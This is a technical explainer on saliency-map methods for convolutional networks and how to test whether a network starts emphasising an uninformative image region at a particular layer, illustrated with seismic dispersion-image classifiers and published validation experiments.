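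Averaging over layers, as Crocker and colleagues did for their summary maps, can also make the maps worse. Rebuffi and colleagues combined the maps of several layers using a few sets of weights. With VGG16, an older 16-layer network, the best combination of Grad-CAM maps scored 80.6 percent, against 86.6 percent for the best single layer. Combining layers slightly improved the score for the product that HiResCAM uses, from 86.4 to 86.9 percent.

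### NormGrad and the link to training

Rebuffi and colleagues propose their own method, NormGrad, which starts from a different question: if the network took one more training step on this image, which locations would change the layer's weights most? For a layer with 1-by-1 filters, the change is a sum with one term per location, and the size of each term is the product of two lengths:

NormGrad(i, j) = √(Σₖ gₖ(i, j)²) · √(Σₖ Aₖ(i, j)²)

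NormGrad uses the gradients of the training error. With the gradients from the made-up layer above, it would give the top left cell 5 × 1.41 = 7.1, the top right cell 3 × 2 = 6, and both bottom cells zero. The top left cell scores highest because NormGrad measures the size of the influence and ignores its direction. Ignoring direction makes NormGrad less specific to a class than HiResCAM, so Rebuffi and colleagues also offer a selective version that keeps only positive products. On ResNet50, the best layer scored 84.6 percent for NormGrad and 87.4 percent for the selective version, compared with 90.2 percent for the HiResCAM product.

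NormGrad is still a natural method to use when studying overfitting, because a network can fit noise only through training steps. A high score in a corner of an image would show that the corner can still change the weights, but not whether it changed them earlier in training or whether the change would help on new images.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* connects training images to test predictions more directly. It measures how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's weights, then maps how that similarity depends on each pixel of the training image. It also examines the role of individual layers. If the corner of a training image affects predictions on many test images, the network has probably learned a recurring pattern rather than only memorised noise.

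### Noise in the gradients

Methods that avoid averaging can be affected by erratic gradients at individual cells. Rao and colleagues found that the product of activation and gradient located objects about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, but poorly at the input and at a middle layer. Blurring the maps helped a lot in one network, VGG11, but not in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the activations.

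One source of the noise is the way filters move across the input. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) describe a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two cells at a time. The filter multiplies each input cell by only one of the four weights, so a quarter of the cells get a gradient of −1 and the rest get 1. This produces a regular grid pattern unrelated to the picture. They remove it by averaging four slightly shifted copies of the gradient during the backward pass, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

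The seismic networks shrink their feature maps with max pooling instead, which has a similar side effect. Each pooling window passes on only its largest value, so only the cell with that value receives a gradient. Just before a 3-by-1 pooling step, at least two-thirds of the cells have a gradient of zero. Investigators can avoid these gaps by computing the saliency map just after the pooling step, or reduce them by blurring the saliency map.

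Herdt and colleagues also compared hidden layers with the input layer. They used plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one) and DeepLift (which traces differences from a reference input and is part of Deep SHAP). For each of four networks, they measured how the output changed as they revealed or deleted pixels in order of importance, which gave eight comparisons. A hidden layer gave the best result in six of them, and Grad-CAM at the last layer in none.

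### Relevance propagation, stopped at a chosen layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation begins with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats the division layer by layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, give the basic rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the lower layer contributes to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of the contributions to unit j. If two units contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with relevance 4, they receive relevance of 3 and 1. To get a map for a hidden layer, an investigator stops propagating relevance at that layer and adds up the relevance of all the units at each location.

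The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two units contribute 6 and −5 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive relevances of 6 and −5, both much larger in magnitude than the 1 being divided. Practical versions therefore add a stabilising term to the divisor or treat positive and negative contributions separately, and the choice affects the map. The basic rule adds little to the methods above, because in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLU and max pooling, it gives the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient.

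Bach and colleagues bring the hidden-layer map back to the size of the input by ignoring the filters' weights below a chosen cut-off layer and spreading each unit's relevance evenly over its receptive field. In the fifth layer of the 3-by-3 seismic network, each cell's relevance would cover a far larger area than the block that ordinary enlargement gives it. The map would be blurrier but would show more accurately where the evidence could have come from. A bright corner that disappeared from this map would have been too small for the layer to locate reliably.

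### SMOE Scale: activity from a forward pass alone

Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, wanted a method cheap enough for robots and phones. Their SMOE Scale needs no gradients and no masked inputs. At each location, it takes the column of values that the layer's r activation maps have there, x₁ to xᵣ, with mean μ, and computes

SMOE = μ · ( log₂ μ − average of log₂ xₖ )

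The score is high when the column has a high mean and uneven values. The idea is that a location is informative if a few filters respond strongly to it, rather than all of them equally. For the column (2, 2, 2, 2), the mean is 2. The logarithm of the mean (log₂ 2) and the average of the logarithms are both 1, so the score is 2 × (1 − 1) = 0. The column (5, 1, 1, 1) has the same mean, but its logarithms are 2.32, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.58, so its score is 2 × (1 − 0.58), or about 0.84.

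Many activations are exactly zero after ReLU, and zero has no logarithm, so Mundhenk and colleagues add 0.000001 to every value. The logarithm of that number is about −20, so the column (8, 0, 0, 0) scores about 30, even though its mean is also 2. The score therefore depends heavily on how many filters output zero at a location, as well as on the mean.

The calculation adds at most 1 percent to the computation needed to run ResNet50. Mundhenk and colleagues apply it at five depths, just before each point where the network shrinks its feature maps. They rescale each saliency map using its own mean and spread, so a bright area stands out from the rest of its own layer but is not necessarily more active than a dim area in another layer.

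A single picture shows all five depths using colour. A pixel's hue gives the average depth of its activity, running through the rainbow from violet for the earliest layer to red for the last. Strong colour means the activity is concentrated in one layer, and white means it is equal in all five. Brightness shows the highest activity at any depth.

With this formula, a corner that is inactive in the first two of five layers and equally active in the last three would appear yellow-green, while one active only in the first two would appear blue-violet. Because the formula averages across layers, a pixel active in only the first and last layers has the same green hue as one active only in the third, though its colour is paler. The picture helps to spot regions that become active late quickly, but the separate maps are needed to identify the layer.

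Mundhenk and colleagues expect activity to concentrate on relevant locations as a network discards irrelevant information. In tests that involved masking activations and retraining the later layers, maps from deeper layers were generally more accurate, which supports this expectation. The seismic maps appear to show the reverse, with the ridge highlighted in early layers and faint areas in later ones. That is unusual, although these maps came from a different method and a very different kind of image.

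SMOE Scale shows where filters respond, but it is not tied to a class or any other output, and later layers may not use the response. Mundhenk and colleagues partly address this by multiplying the SMOE map by a map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They also multiply it by the inverse of that map to show locations that are active but play no part in the class decision.

### Choosing a method

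It makes sense to compute both a SMOE map and a HiResCAM map at each layer when a corner looks suspicious. If the corner is bright only in the SMOE map, the layer responds to it, but small changes in that response would hardly affect the output. If it is bright in both maps, the response probably matters to the output, and it is worth changing the corner itself to test the prediction. Score-CAM maps are still useful for comparison with the published seismic results.

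| Method | Cost for one image | Resolution | Tied to a chosen output? | At early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | Coarse, because it works best at the last layer | Yes | Poor |
| Score-CAM | One forward pass per activation map | Coarse at the last layer | Yes, but only weakly if the weights are nearly equal | Possible, but locates objects less well |
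| HiResCAM | One forward and one backward pass | One value per cell of the layer | Yes | Usable but noisy, with no guarantee |
| LayerCAM | One forward and one backward pass | One value per cell | Yes | Designed for this, but ignores negative gradients |
| NormGrad | One forward and one backward pass | One value per cell | Weakly; more so in the selective version | Usable |
| Relevance propagation | One forward pass and one modified backward pass | One value per cell, or spread over receptive fields | Yes | Usable, but depends on the rule |
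| DeepLift | A few passes, including one for the reference input | One value per cell | Yes | Often better than at the input |
| Integrated gradients | Many forward and backward passes | One value per cell | Yes | Often better than at the input |
| SMOE Scale | One forward pass plus up to 1 percent | One value per cell | No | Usable, but shows only activity |

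## Marking the region and locating the layer where emphasis begins

To show that a network starts to emphasise an empty region at a particular layer, an investigator needs a fixed region and a number for how strongly each layer emphasises it. The investigator has to choose the region before looking at the maps, because a region drawn around a bright patch in a map will necessarily be bright in that map.

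Crocker and colleagues had physical reasons for outlining two areas on their example image, one away from the ridge and one along the bottom. In their layer-by-layer comparison, however, the outlines surround the highlighted patches on the maps. These outlines help readers see the patches, but they don't measure how much the emphasis on one fixed area grew from layer to layer.

### Ways to mark a region

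The easiest way to mark the region is to use domain knowledge. For a dispersion image, an investigator could mark every pixel with less than a tenth of the peak power at its frequency, or mark a fixed corner. The risk is that the knowledge is wrong, as it can be for the borders of photographs. The outline can also be too loose. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) gives the example of an aeroplane taking off, whose bounding box includes a lot of background because the aeroplane is slim and tilted. A box around an "empty" area can also include some of the signal, so it makes sense to leave a margin around the signal.

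To ensure that the region is uninformative, the investigator can replace it in every image with random values unrelated to the target, then retrain the network. If the new network still emphasises the region, hidden information about the target cannot be the reason. But the result applies to the retrained network rather than the original, and artificial noise may be easier or harder to ignore than the region's original content.

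Planting something informative also helps to check that the maps can detect a region the network has learned to use. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes such a test on small photographs of dogs, ships and automobiles, where a planted patch became a sign of the class "dog". As the patch became more common in the training set, a larger fraction of the attribution fell on it.

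The layer where emphasis begins also depends on the kind of content, though. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares two 18-layer networks whose training images were identical except that one set had an artificial feature in the images showing disease. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers showed where each network became confident. Diffuse noise made the network overconfident in its earliest layers, while localised marks had little effect until later ones. The layer where a network begins to emphasise a planted speckle is therefore a poor guide to where it begins to emphasise a natural smudge.

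A more direct test is to train a second network on the region alone, with the rest of each image blanked out, and see whether it beats chance on held-out images. For a classifier, chance means always guessing the most common class. For the seismic networks, which trained on absolute error, it would mean always predicting the median velocity at each output pixel. If the second network beats chance, the region is informative.

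Failure to beat the baseline is weaker evidence, because the second network may have trained badly. The test can also give a false success if the region's outline differs between images. If the region is "everything away from the ridge", the blanked-out hole has the shape of the ridge, and the network can use that shape to get the answer. Using a fixed corner as the region avoids this problem.

A region that is useless alone may still help when combined with the rest of the image. Suppose the target is 0 or 1, and the region holds a random 0 or 1. Another pixel holds 1 if the region and the target differ, and 0 if they match. Neither value alone helps predict the target, but the two together determine it. Suppressor variables, which help a network subtract noise, are a more natural example.

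To detect information that the region provides only in combination with the rest of the image, the investigator can train one set of networks on whole images and another on images with only the region blanked out. If both sets do equally well on held-out images, the region adds nothing that this kind of network can use.

### Region share and enrichment

With the region fixed, two numbers describe the emphasis on it at each layer:

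region share = total of the map's values inside the region / total over the whole map

enrichment = region share / fraction of the image area inside the region

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) calls region share the "Energy Game", and *READ* (2026), which concerns explanations of video classifiers, calls it "Energy". Enrichment divides region share by the fraction of the image the region covers, because a region covering half the image would get half of an even map. An enrichment of 1 therefore means no special emphasis, and the maximum is 1 divided by the area fraction.

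The following example is invented. The region covers 10 percent of the image, and the network has five convolutional layers.

| Layer | Region share | Enrichment | Enrichment in an untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 22% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With an even map as the baseline, emphasis begins at layer 3, where enrichment first exceeds 1. But an untrained copy of the network reaches 1.5 at that layer, so the trained network emphasizes the region less there than its architecture alone would. With the untrained copy as the baseline, emphasis begins at layer 4.

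*Analyzing Classifiers* uses a related measure that divides the average relevance outside an object's box by the average inside it. The same kind of ratio for the invented region at layer 5 is (30/10) / (70/90), or about 3.9. It is higher than the enrichment of 3.0 because it compares the region with the rest of the image rather than the whole image.

Both measures assume the map has no negative values. When a method produces negative values, as HiResCAM does, the investigator can use absolute values or calculate separate shares for the positive and negative parts.

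A few extreme pixels can also dominate a total. When *Restricting the Flow* (2020) tried ranking attribution methods by the total score inside an object's box, plain gradient maps came out best for ResNet-50 because a few pixels had very large scores. The paper instead counts how many of the n highest-scoring pixels fall inside a box of n pixels. The same count works for a low-information region, and dividing the fraction of those n pixels that fall inside by the region's share of the image area again gives 1 for a random map.

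The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *READ*, one method more often placed its single brightest point inside the marked boxes, while another placed a larger fraction of its positive total there. If the region's total and its pixel count place the start of the emphasis at different layers, a few pixels are probably responsible and are worth looking at directly.

### Controls for the onset layer

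An untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture but new random weights, shows how much emphasis comes from the architecture, the map method and the brightness of the image. For example, a filter with negative weights and a positive bias (a constant added to its output) responds most where the input is dark. An untrained network can have many such filters, so its maps can highlight an empty corner. Several copies are better than one because the maps vary with the random weights.

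Training the same design several times from different starting weights shows whether the emphasis consistently begins at the same layer. Crocker and colleagues found that emphasis on the bottom right corner began at the third layer in networks with two different filter shapes. This is some evidence that the starting layer is stable, but they did not report repeated runs of either design.

The onset can vary from one image to the next, so many images are necessary, and reporting a single onset layer would hide the variation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied a related transition in image classifiers. They removed a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird, and found the layer after which changing activations at the cue's original location no longer undid the cue's effect. For a 50-layer network on bird pictures, the median layer was 61 percent of the way through,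 and the middle half of the cases ranged from 54 to 69 percent.

The images should include held-out ones. If the region's enrichment is clearly higher on training images than on held-out images, it is more plausible that the network has memorised noise. If the enrichment is the same on both, the network is responding to something that recurs across both sets.

The last control is a region of equal size elsewhere in the same maps. It should be about as faint as the marked region and as close to the border, since both properties affect the maps. For the bottom right corner of a dispersion image, the top right corner is a natural choice if the ridge doesn't cross it. If both corners become bright in the maps at the same layer, their contents probably have little to do with it.

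A practical rule is to call a layer the onset only if the region's enrichment exceeds that of all the controls at that layer and the next. Wang and Lu use a similar rule, requiring their transition to last for a set number of consecutive layers, so one odd layer doesn't count. In the invented example, layer 4 passes because the region's enrichment also exceeds the untrained copy's at layer 5.

Without such controls, researchers can easily read too much into a sequence of maps. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, made Grad-CAM maps at the four stages of a network that recognises hand signs. From the maps of three images, they concluded that the network learns to reject the background between the second and third stages. But Grad-CAM tends to locate objects badly in early layers, so the early maps could look unfocused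 even if the network was already ignoring the background.

Ahmed and Syfullah also point out that accuracy fell by 7.6 points when they removed the second stage and retrained, and by 11.3 points when they removed the third. But it also fell by 11.2 points when they removed the first stage and by 20.8 when they removed the fourth, so the drops are not specific to the middle of the network.

### How depth alone can produce an onset

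Repeated filtering spreads a signal out, so a dark region tends to brighten in deeper maps even if no layer has any use for it. A row of nine input cells is enough to show this. The middle cell holds 9, the others hold 0, and the marked region is the last three cells. Each layer replaces every group of three neighbouring cells with their average, without padding:

- Layer 1: 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0
- Layer 2: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
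- Layer 3: 2, 2.33, 2

If the investigator stretches each row back to nine cells in equal blocks, the region's enrichment is 0 in the input, then 0.33, 0.78 and 0.95 in the three layers. Anyone looking at the maps in order would see the region grow brighter, even though it contains nothing and the filters never change.

Blurring of this kind raises enrichment towards 1 but not above it. Padding and filters that respond to darkness can raise it above 1. A rise from 0.4 to 1.2, as in the first three layers of the invented example, is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use the region.

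This matters for the seismic maps because their early layers followed the bright ridge closely, so enrichment in any faint area would start low and have plenty of room to rise. Comparing the maps with those from an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the rise comes from depth.

### What a cell in a deep map has read

A cell in a deep map depends on far more of the input than the patch it covers when the map is stretched to the input's size. The published layer sizes of the five-layer 3-by-3 seismic network show how its receptive field grows from layer to layer. The receptive-field rule given earlier also applies to pooling layers, with the width of the pooling window in place of the filter width.

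The first convolution has a receptive field 3 pixels high. The first pooling step has a window 3 cells high, which adds 2 pixels and makes the field 5 pixels high. It also moves 3 cells at a time, so vertically adjacent cells in its output are 3 pixels apart. The second convolution therefore adds 2 × 3 = 6 pixels, for a height of 11. The second pooling step adds another 6, for a height of 17, and increases the spacing to 9 pixels. The third convolution then adds 2 × 9 = 18, for a height of 35.

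The third pooling step only shrinks the width, so the fourth convolution adds another 18 and makes the height 53. The fourth pooling step adds 18 again and raises the multiplier to 27. The fifth convolution then adds 54, for a final height of 125. The same calculation for the width gives 3, 5, 7, 15 and 39.

| Layer | Map size (cells) | Receptive field of one cell (pixels) | Share of the input it reads | Patch it covers after stretching (pixels) |
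|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 × 74 | 3 × 3 | 0.03% | 1 × 1 |
| 2 | 130 × 72 | 11 × 5 | 0.2% | 3 × 1 |
| 3 | 41 × 70 | 35 × 7 | 0.8% | 10 × 1 |
| 4 | 39 × 21 | 53 × 15 | 2.6% | 10 × 4 |
| 5 | 11 × 5 | 125 × 39 | 16% | 36 × 15 |

Suppose the investigator marks a corner 80 speeds high and 38 frequencies wide, a tenth of the dispersion image. Even the outermost fifth-layer cell in that corner gets only about 60 percent of its input from the marked region. The rest comes from outside, where the ridge might be.

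Stretching also shifts responses towards the edge of the image. The outermost cell's receptive field extends 125 pixels inwards from the edge, so its centre is about 62 pixels in, but the stretched patch is centred only 18 pixels in. A response to something well inside the image can therefore appear as a bright corner.

The shift matters more because pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) describes this influence as a two-dimensional bell curve and uses that curve, instead of ordinary interpolation, to spread each cell's value over the image. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a stretched map can, in the worst case, miss the pixel responsible for a prediction.

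This explanation works well for the corners in the fifth layer of the seismic networks, but less well for the third layer, where the bottom right corner first appeared. A third-layer cell covers only 35 speeds and 7 frequencies, or a single frequency in the network with 3-by-1 filters. In that network, the lowest third-layer cell at the right edge could respond to the ridge only if the ridge dropped below about 170 metres per second at that frequency. Cells higher up could cover faster waves, so the size of the bright patch matters, but the third-layer emphasis probably has a more local cause.

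The layer sizes also show that part of the input can't affect the prediction. Pooling drops leftover rows and columns that don't fill a whole window, so in the 3-by-3 network the last five rows and the last column of the input never reach the fifth layer. A fifth-layer map stretched to the input's size still gives them a colour.

Other designs can make the mismatch worse. Ahmed and Syfullah say each cell in their final 14-by-14 map corresponds to a 16-by-16 patch of the input, which is true when the map is stretched over the image. But their network also rescales its activation maps by an amount calculated from averages and maxima over the whole map, so every cell can depend on every part of the image.

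To calculate a better region share, the investigator can leave the map at its original size and weight each cell by the fraction of its receptive field inside the region. A fifth-layer corner cell would then contribute about 60 percent of its value to the region's total. This makes the result less precise at deep layers, but it doesn't attribute evidence to the corner that might have come from elsewhere. The area fraction needs the same weighting so that an even map still has an enrichment of 1.

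### Normalisation, interpolation and padding

Software usually rescales each saliency map separately before displaying it, so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Dividing by the largest value leaves region share unchanged, but subtracting the smallest value can change it greatly. Suppose every pixel in a region covering a tenth of the image has the value 0.6, and every other pixel has 0.5. The region's share is 0.06 / 0.51, or 12 percent, and its enrichment is 1.2. After subtraction, the region's pixels have the value 0.1 and all others have 0, so the region's share is 100 percent and its enrichment is 10.

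The rescaling that Mundhenk and colleagues use for their SMOE maps also changes region shares. It is safest to calculate region share from the raw map and rescale only for display.

Raw totals are not comparable between layers. In *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) divided the weights of one layer by 4 and multiplied those of the next layer by 4. This changed the size of the network's gradient maps but not its output. Region share avoids this problem because a factor that scales the whole map cancels out.

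Interpolation blends neighbouring cells, which spreads a bright cell's value across the edge of the region. The effect is small at the first layer but large at the fifth, where a marked corner of 80 by 38 pixels is about two cells high and two and a half wide. Calculating region share on the original grid avoids the blending. A region smaller than one of a layer's cells is too small to measure at that layer.

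Padding can create false emphasis at the border. A 3-by-3 filter centred on a corner cell of a zero-padded map covers four real values and five zeros. If all the real values and weights are 1, the filter outputs 9 in the middle of the map, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. An edge-detecting filter can respond strongly to the artificial step between the real values and the zeros. The effect spreads inwards with each further layer.

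The seismic network's shrinking map sizes show that it used no padding, so zeros at the border cannot explain its bright corners. Without padding, a corner pixel falls under only one position of a 3-by-3 filter, while an interior pixel falls under nine. This should make the network less sensitive to the extreme corner, though the lack of padding also causes the outward shift in stretched maps.

### How much of the region each layer discards

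Saliency maps estimate how a region affects the output. An investigator can also ask how much of the region's detail survives at each layer, whether or not the output depends on it. Mundhenk and colleagues expect deeper layers to discard irrelevant input, and *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) gives this expectation a basis in information theory. If it holds, less of an empty region's detail should survive in deeper layers.

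Ma and colleagues measure this by adding random noise to every pixel. They look for the largest amounts of noise that keep the layer's activations within a fixed tolerance. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise on pixel i, the information discarded from that pixel is

Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe)

The second term is a constant. If a layer has kept little of a pixel's detail, the pixel can take a lot of noise and gets a high score. Suppose a layer has a single output, 3a + 0.5b, where a and b are pixels. The output is six times as sensitive to a as to b, so b can take six times as much noise, and its score is higher by log 6, or about 1.8. To make layers comparable, Ma and colleagues set the tolerance according to how much each layer's activations vary when the whole input receives a small, fixed amount of noise.

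They then calculate a "concentration" score, the average H over the background minus the average over the object. On photographs of birds, VGG networks kept more of the background than the older AlexNet did in low layers, but concentrated more on the bird in high layers. The equivalent score for a low-information region is the average H inside the region minus the average outside, which should grow with depth. If it shrank at the layer where the saliency maps highlight the region, the two methods would support each other.

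H depends on the absolute size of the noise, so faint regions need care. A layer may tolerate much less noise in a faint corner than on the ridge, yet that noise may still be much larger than the corner's natural variation. Dividing σᵢ by the pixel's usual spread across images would give a fairer comparison.

A layer can also use a pixel without preserving it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a layer that outputs the sum of all its inputs, which uses every pixel but makes it impossible to recover any single one. They therefore also train a decoder, a network that reconstructs the image from a layer's activations, and measure how uncertain the reconstruction is.

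Another approach mixes a layer's activations with noise and estimates how much information gets through. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that the usual version overestimates the information at early layers, because it relies on an assumption that is reasonable only for deep layers. If the estimates fall with depth, this error may be part of the reason.

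Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a simple decoder could use a layer's output to reconstruct the patches that the layer takes as input. In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, the recoverable share of the variance fell from about 100 percent at the first layer to between 10 and 40 percent at the last, counting only layers with filters wider than one cell. The share fell less in MobileNetV2, to 66 percent, and EfficientNet-B0 ended at 79 percent after a rise at its last layer.

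Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's weights in turn with random ones. The average difference in recoverability was small, between −10 and +4 percentage points across 13 networks, and in 10 of them the trained layers preserved slightly less than the random ones. Most of the loss therefore came from the architecture and the layers' inputs rather than the layer's trained weights. This is good evidence for including random-weight controls in any study of layers, although this control differs from an untrained copy of the network because the earlier layers keep their training.

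They did not compare regions, but the method works on patches, so it would allow this. An investigator could sample patches inside and outside the corner and calculate the recoverable share for each group. The groups need separate decoders, or at least separate variances, because a decoder that minimises overall error will favour the high-variance patches around the ridge. The method also covers only one layer at a time, so it can't show how much of the original corner remains after five layers.

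Wang and Lu's method follows a region through the network. They run the network on an image with a cue and on a matching image without it, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The cue's "locality" at each layer is the share of the difference that falls inside the cue's original area, which makes it a region share for changes in activation. In 80 to 88 percent of cases, locality fell before the cue's effect became impossible to undo at its original location. By the later layers, much of the cue's influence had moved elsewhere in the maps.

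A dark corner in a deep saliency map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the corner, because the corner's content may have spread to other cells. A bright corner may also reflect something outside it, because its cells' receptive fields can extend beyond the corner. Altering the corners of the seismic images and repeating the subtraction would show where their content goes and whether any of it remains in the bright cells.

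### The onset in the maps and the layers responsible

The layer where a region is first emphasized may not be the layer that learned to use it. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks on clean data and on data skewed to encourage a shortcut, then measured how much each layer contributed to the resulting drop in accuracy. The drop was spread across layers, with shallow layers mostly encoding the misleading features and deeper layers mostly losing features that would have worked on clean data.

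Sound classifiers show a similar pattern. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests whether networks rely on background noise by comparing their accuracy when the usual link between sounds and backgrounds holds and when it doesn't. In a small convolutional network, the accuracy gap was already 5 to 10 percent with the first layer's output and about 10 percent at the end of the network.

Filters in the first two layers of the seismic networks could likewise have passed on details of the corners before the maps showed any emphasis there. If so, removing the later layers would leave those filters in place.

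## Checking that the map is right

Saliency maps have no ground truth, so researchers have checked them by building networks whose output cannot depend on part of the image, and by inserting regions whose content they control.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that its last convolutional layer produces maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then fixed every weight connecting the bottom nine rows of those maps to the next layer at zero. The remaining five rows have receptive fields that reach well down the picture, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows have no effect on the output. This "dead zone" covers 24 percent of the picture.

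The network still classified 66.5 percent of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same design without the block. To test the maps, the researchers made 200 pictures that each showed two animals of the same kind, one near the top and one mostly in the dead zone. Half were spliced photographs, and the rest were made with an image generator.

Each map's score is the square root of the sum of its squared values in the dead zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map scores 0. An even map scores about 49 percent, because the dead zone holds 24 percent of the squared total and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49. Squaring a score gives the dead zone's share of the squared total, which is easier to compare with its share of the map's area.

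| Method | Average score on spliced photographs | Share of the squared total in a map with that score |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 4% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 27% |
| Even map, for comparison | 49 | 24% |

Four related methods scored between 21 and 33. Only EigenCAM, which takes the dominant pattern in the activation maps and ignores the output, did worse than an even map. The errors of Score-CAM and Grad-CAM are therefore real but moderate, although squaring gives little weight to weak highlighting spread over a wide area. The test was also demanding, because an animal of the predicted class activates many of the filters that matter, probably more than an empty corner would.

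The fault comes from using one weight for each activation map. A filter that responds to fur gets a high weight because of the upper animal, and the method applies the same weight to the lower animal.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM has this fault in a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one fully connected layer that ignores the lower half of the maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a location is at least

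(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here V is the number of filters, h and w are the height and width of the activation maps, h′ and w′ are those dimensions after pooling, and τ is the standard deviation of the random weights. ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The bound is above zero wherever that patch is not completely black, even in the half of the image that the network cannot use.

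Each activation map gets a weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at an unseen location is equally likely to be either. ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. In any one random network, an unseen location has roughly an even chance of having a value of zero after ReLU.

Because the bound grows with the brightness of the patch, this kind of error would favor the ridge of a dispersion image over its faint corners. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for the bright corners in the seismic maps, but it adds to the doubts about whether the early maps show reliance on the ridge. Trained filters can also respond to dark areas, so the error could also affect the corners.

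HiResCAM has the opposite problem. Its values are zero in the bottom nine rows of cells, and when the map is stretched over the picture, this blank area covers 61 percent of it. More than half of that area can affect the output through the receptive fields of the cells above. *FAME* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in face-recognition networks with 50 and 101 layers, where cells at the top of the activation maps gathered information from the centre of the face.

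A second blocked design gave similar results. In a variant of their four-photograph grids, Rao and colleagues connected each classifier to only one photograph. When two photographs showed the same class, every activation-based method they tested at the last layer, except LayerCAM, gave importance to both. Backpropagation-based methods were almost perfect at every layer, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero.

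The disconnection matters because a map that highlights the second photograph can be correct for an ordinary network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives an example with two kinds of dog in opposite corners of the grid. Covering either dog changed the score of a network that received both as input, because the dogs share low-level features.

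### A patch of noise in every picture

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) covered the top left corner of every training picture with a 10-by-10 patch of random values. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The patch took up about a tenth of each picture and could not help the network classify it. Test accuracy hardly changed, but the network's gradient maps highlighted the patch.

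Kim and colleagues put the same patch in every picture when they compared saliency methods, and concluded that gradient maps can be inaccurate. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because a gradient measures only sensitivity, and a network can be sensitive to pixels it never needed. Since the patch never varied, training gave the network no reason to become insensitive to it. The map may therefore have correctly shown that the network was sensitive to the patch, even though the patch was useless for the task.

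Kim and colleagues trace the problem to ReLU units. A pixel has a nonzero gradient only if a chain of active units connects it to the output. They propose that networks fail to filter out irrelevant detail as the input passes through the layers, so such chains exist for pixels in the background as well as in the object.

In one test, researchers outlined the objects in 100 pictures and blanked activations at hidden layers. Blanking the object's activations lowered the correct class's score, relative to the highest-scoring other class, more than blanking the background's did. By eye, however, the activation maps appeared to retain background detail about as readily as object detail.

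They also found that background gradients were small in late layers but grew through repeated multiplication on the way back to the input, which would make early gradient maps noisier than late ones. Accumulated gradient noise is unlikely to have caused the corners in the seismic networks, because the corners appeared in the later maps and Score-CAM uses no gradients.

The proposed remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at every unit whose activation times gradient falls below a threshold, which is set separately for each layer, often so that only the top 2 percent of units pass. The RectGrad paper illustrates the rule with the output a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The four products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, the second does, although the first has the largest activation and the fourth has the largest gradient.

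A version of RectGrad put less of its total attribution in the noise patch than any other method, with DeepLIFT close behind. But *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that RectGrad maps change little when random numbers replace the network's weights. Thresholding can also hide a weak but real sensitivity. A dark corner in a RectGrad map is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores that corner.

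### A signal that sits elsewhere in other pictures

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, checked both the map and the network's dependence on the region. Each picture in their BlockMNIST data set has two blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, holds a square with two diagonals, whatever the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

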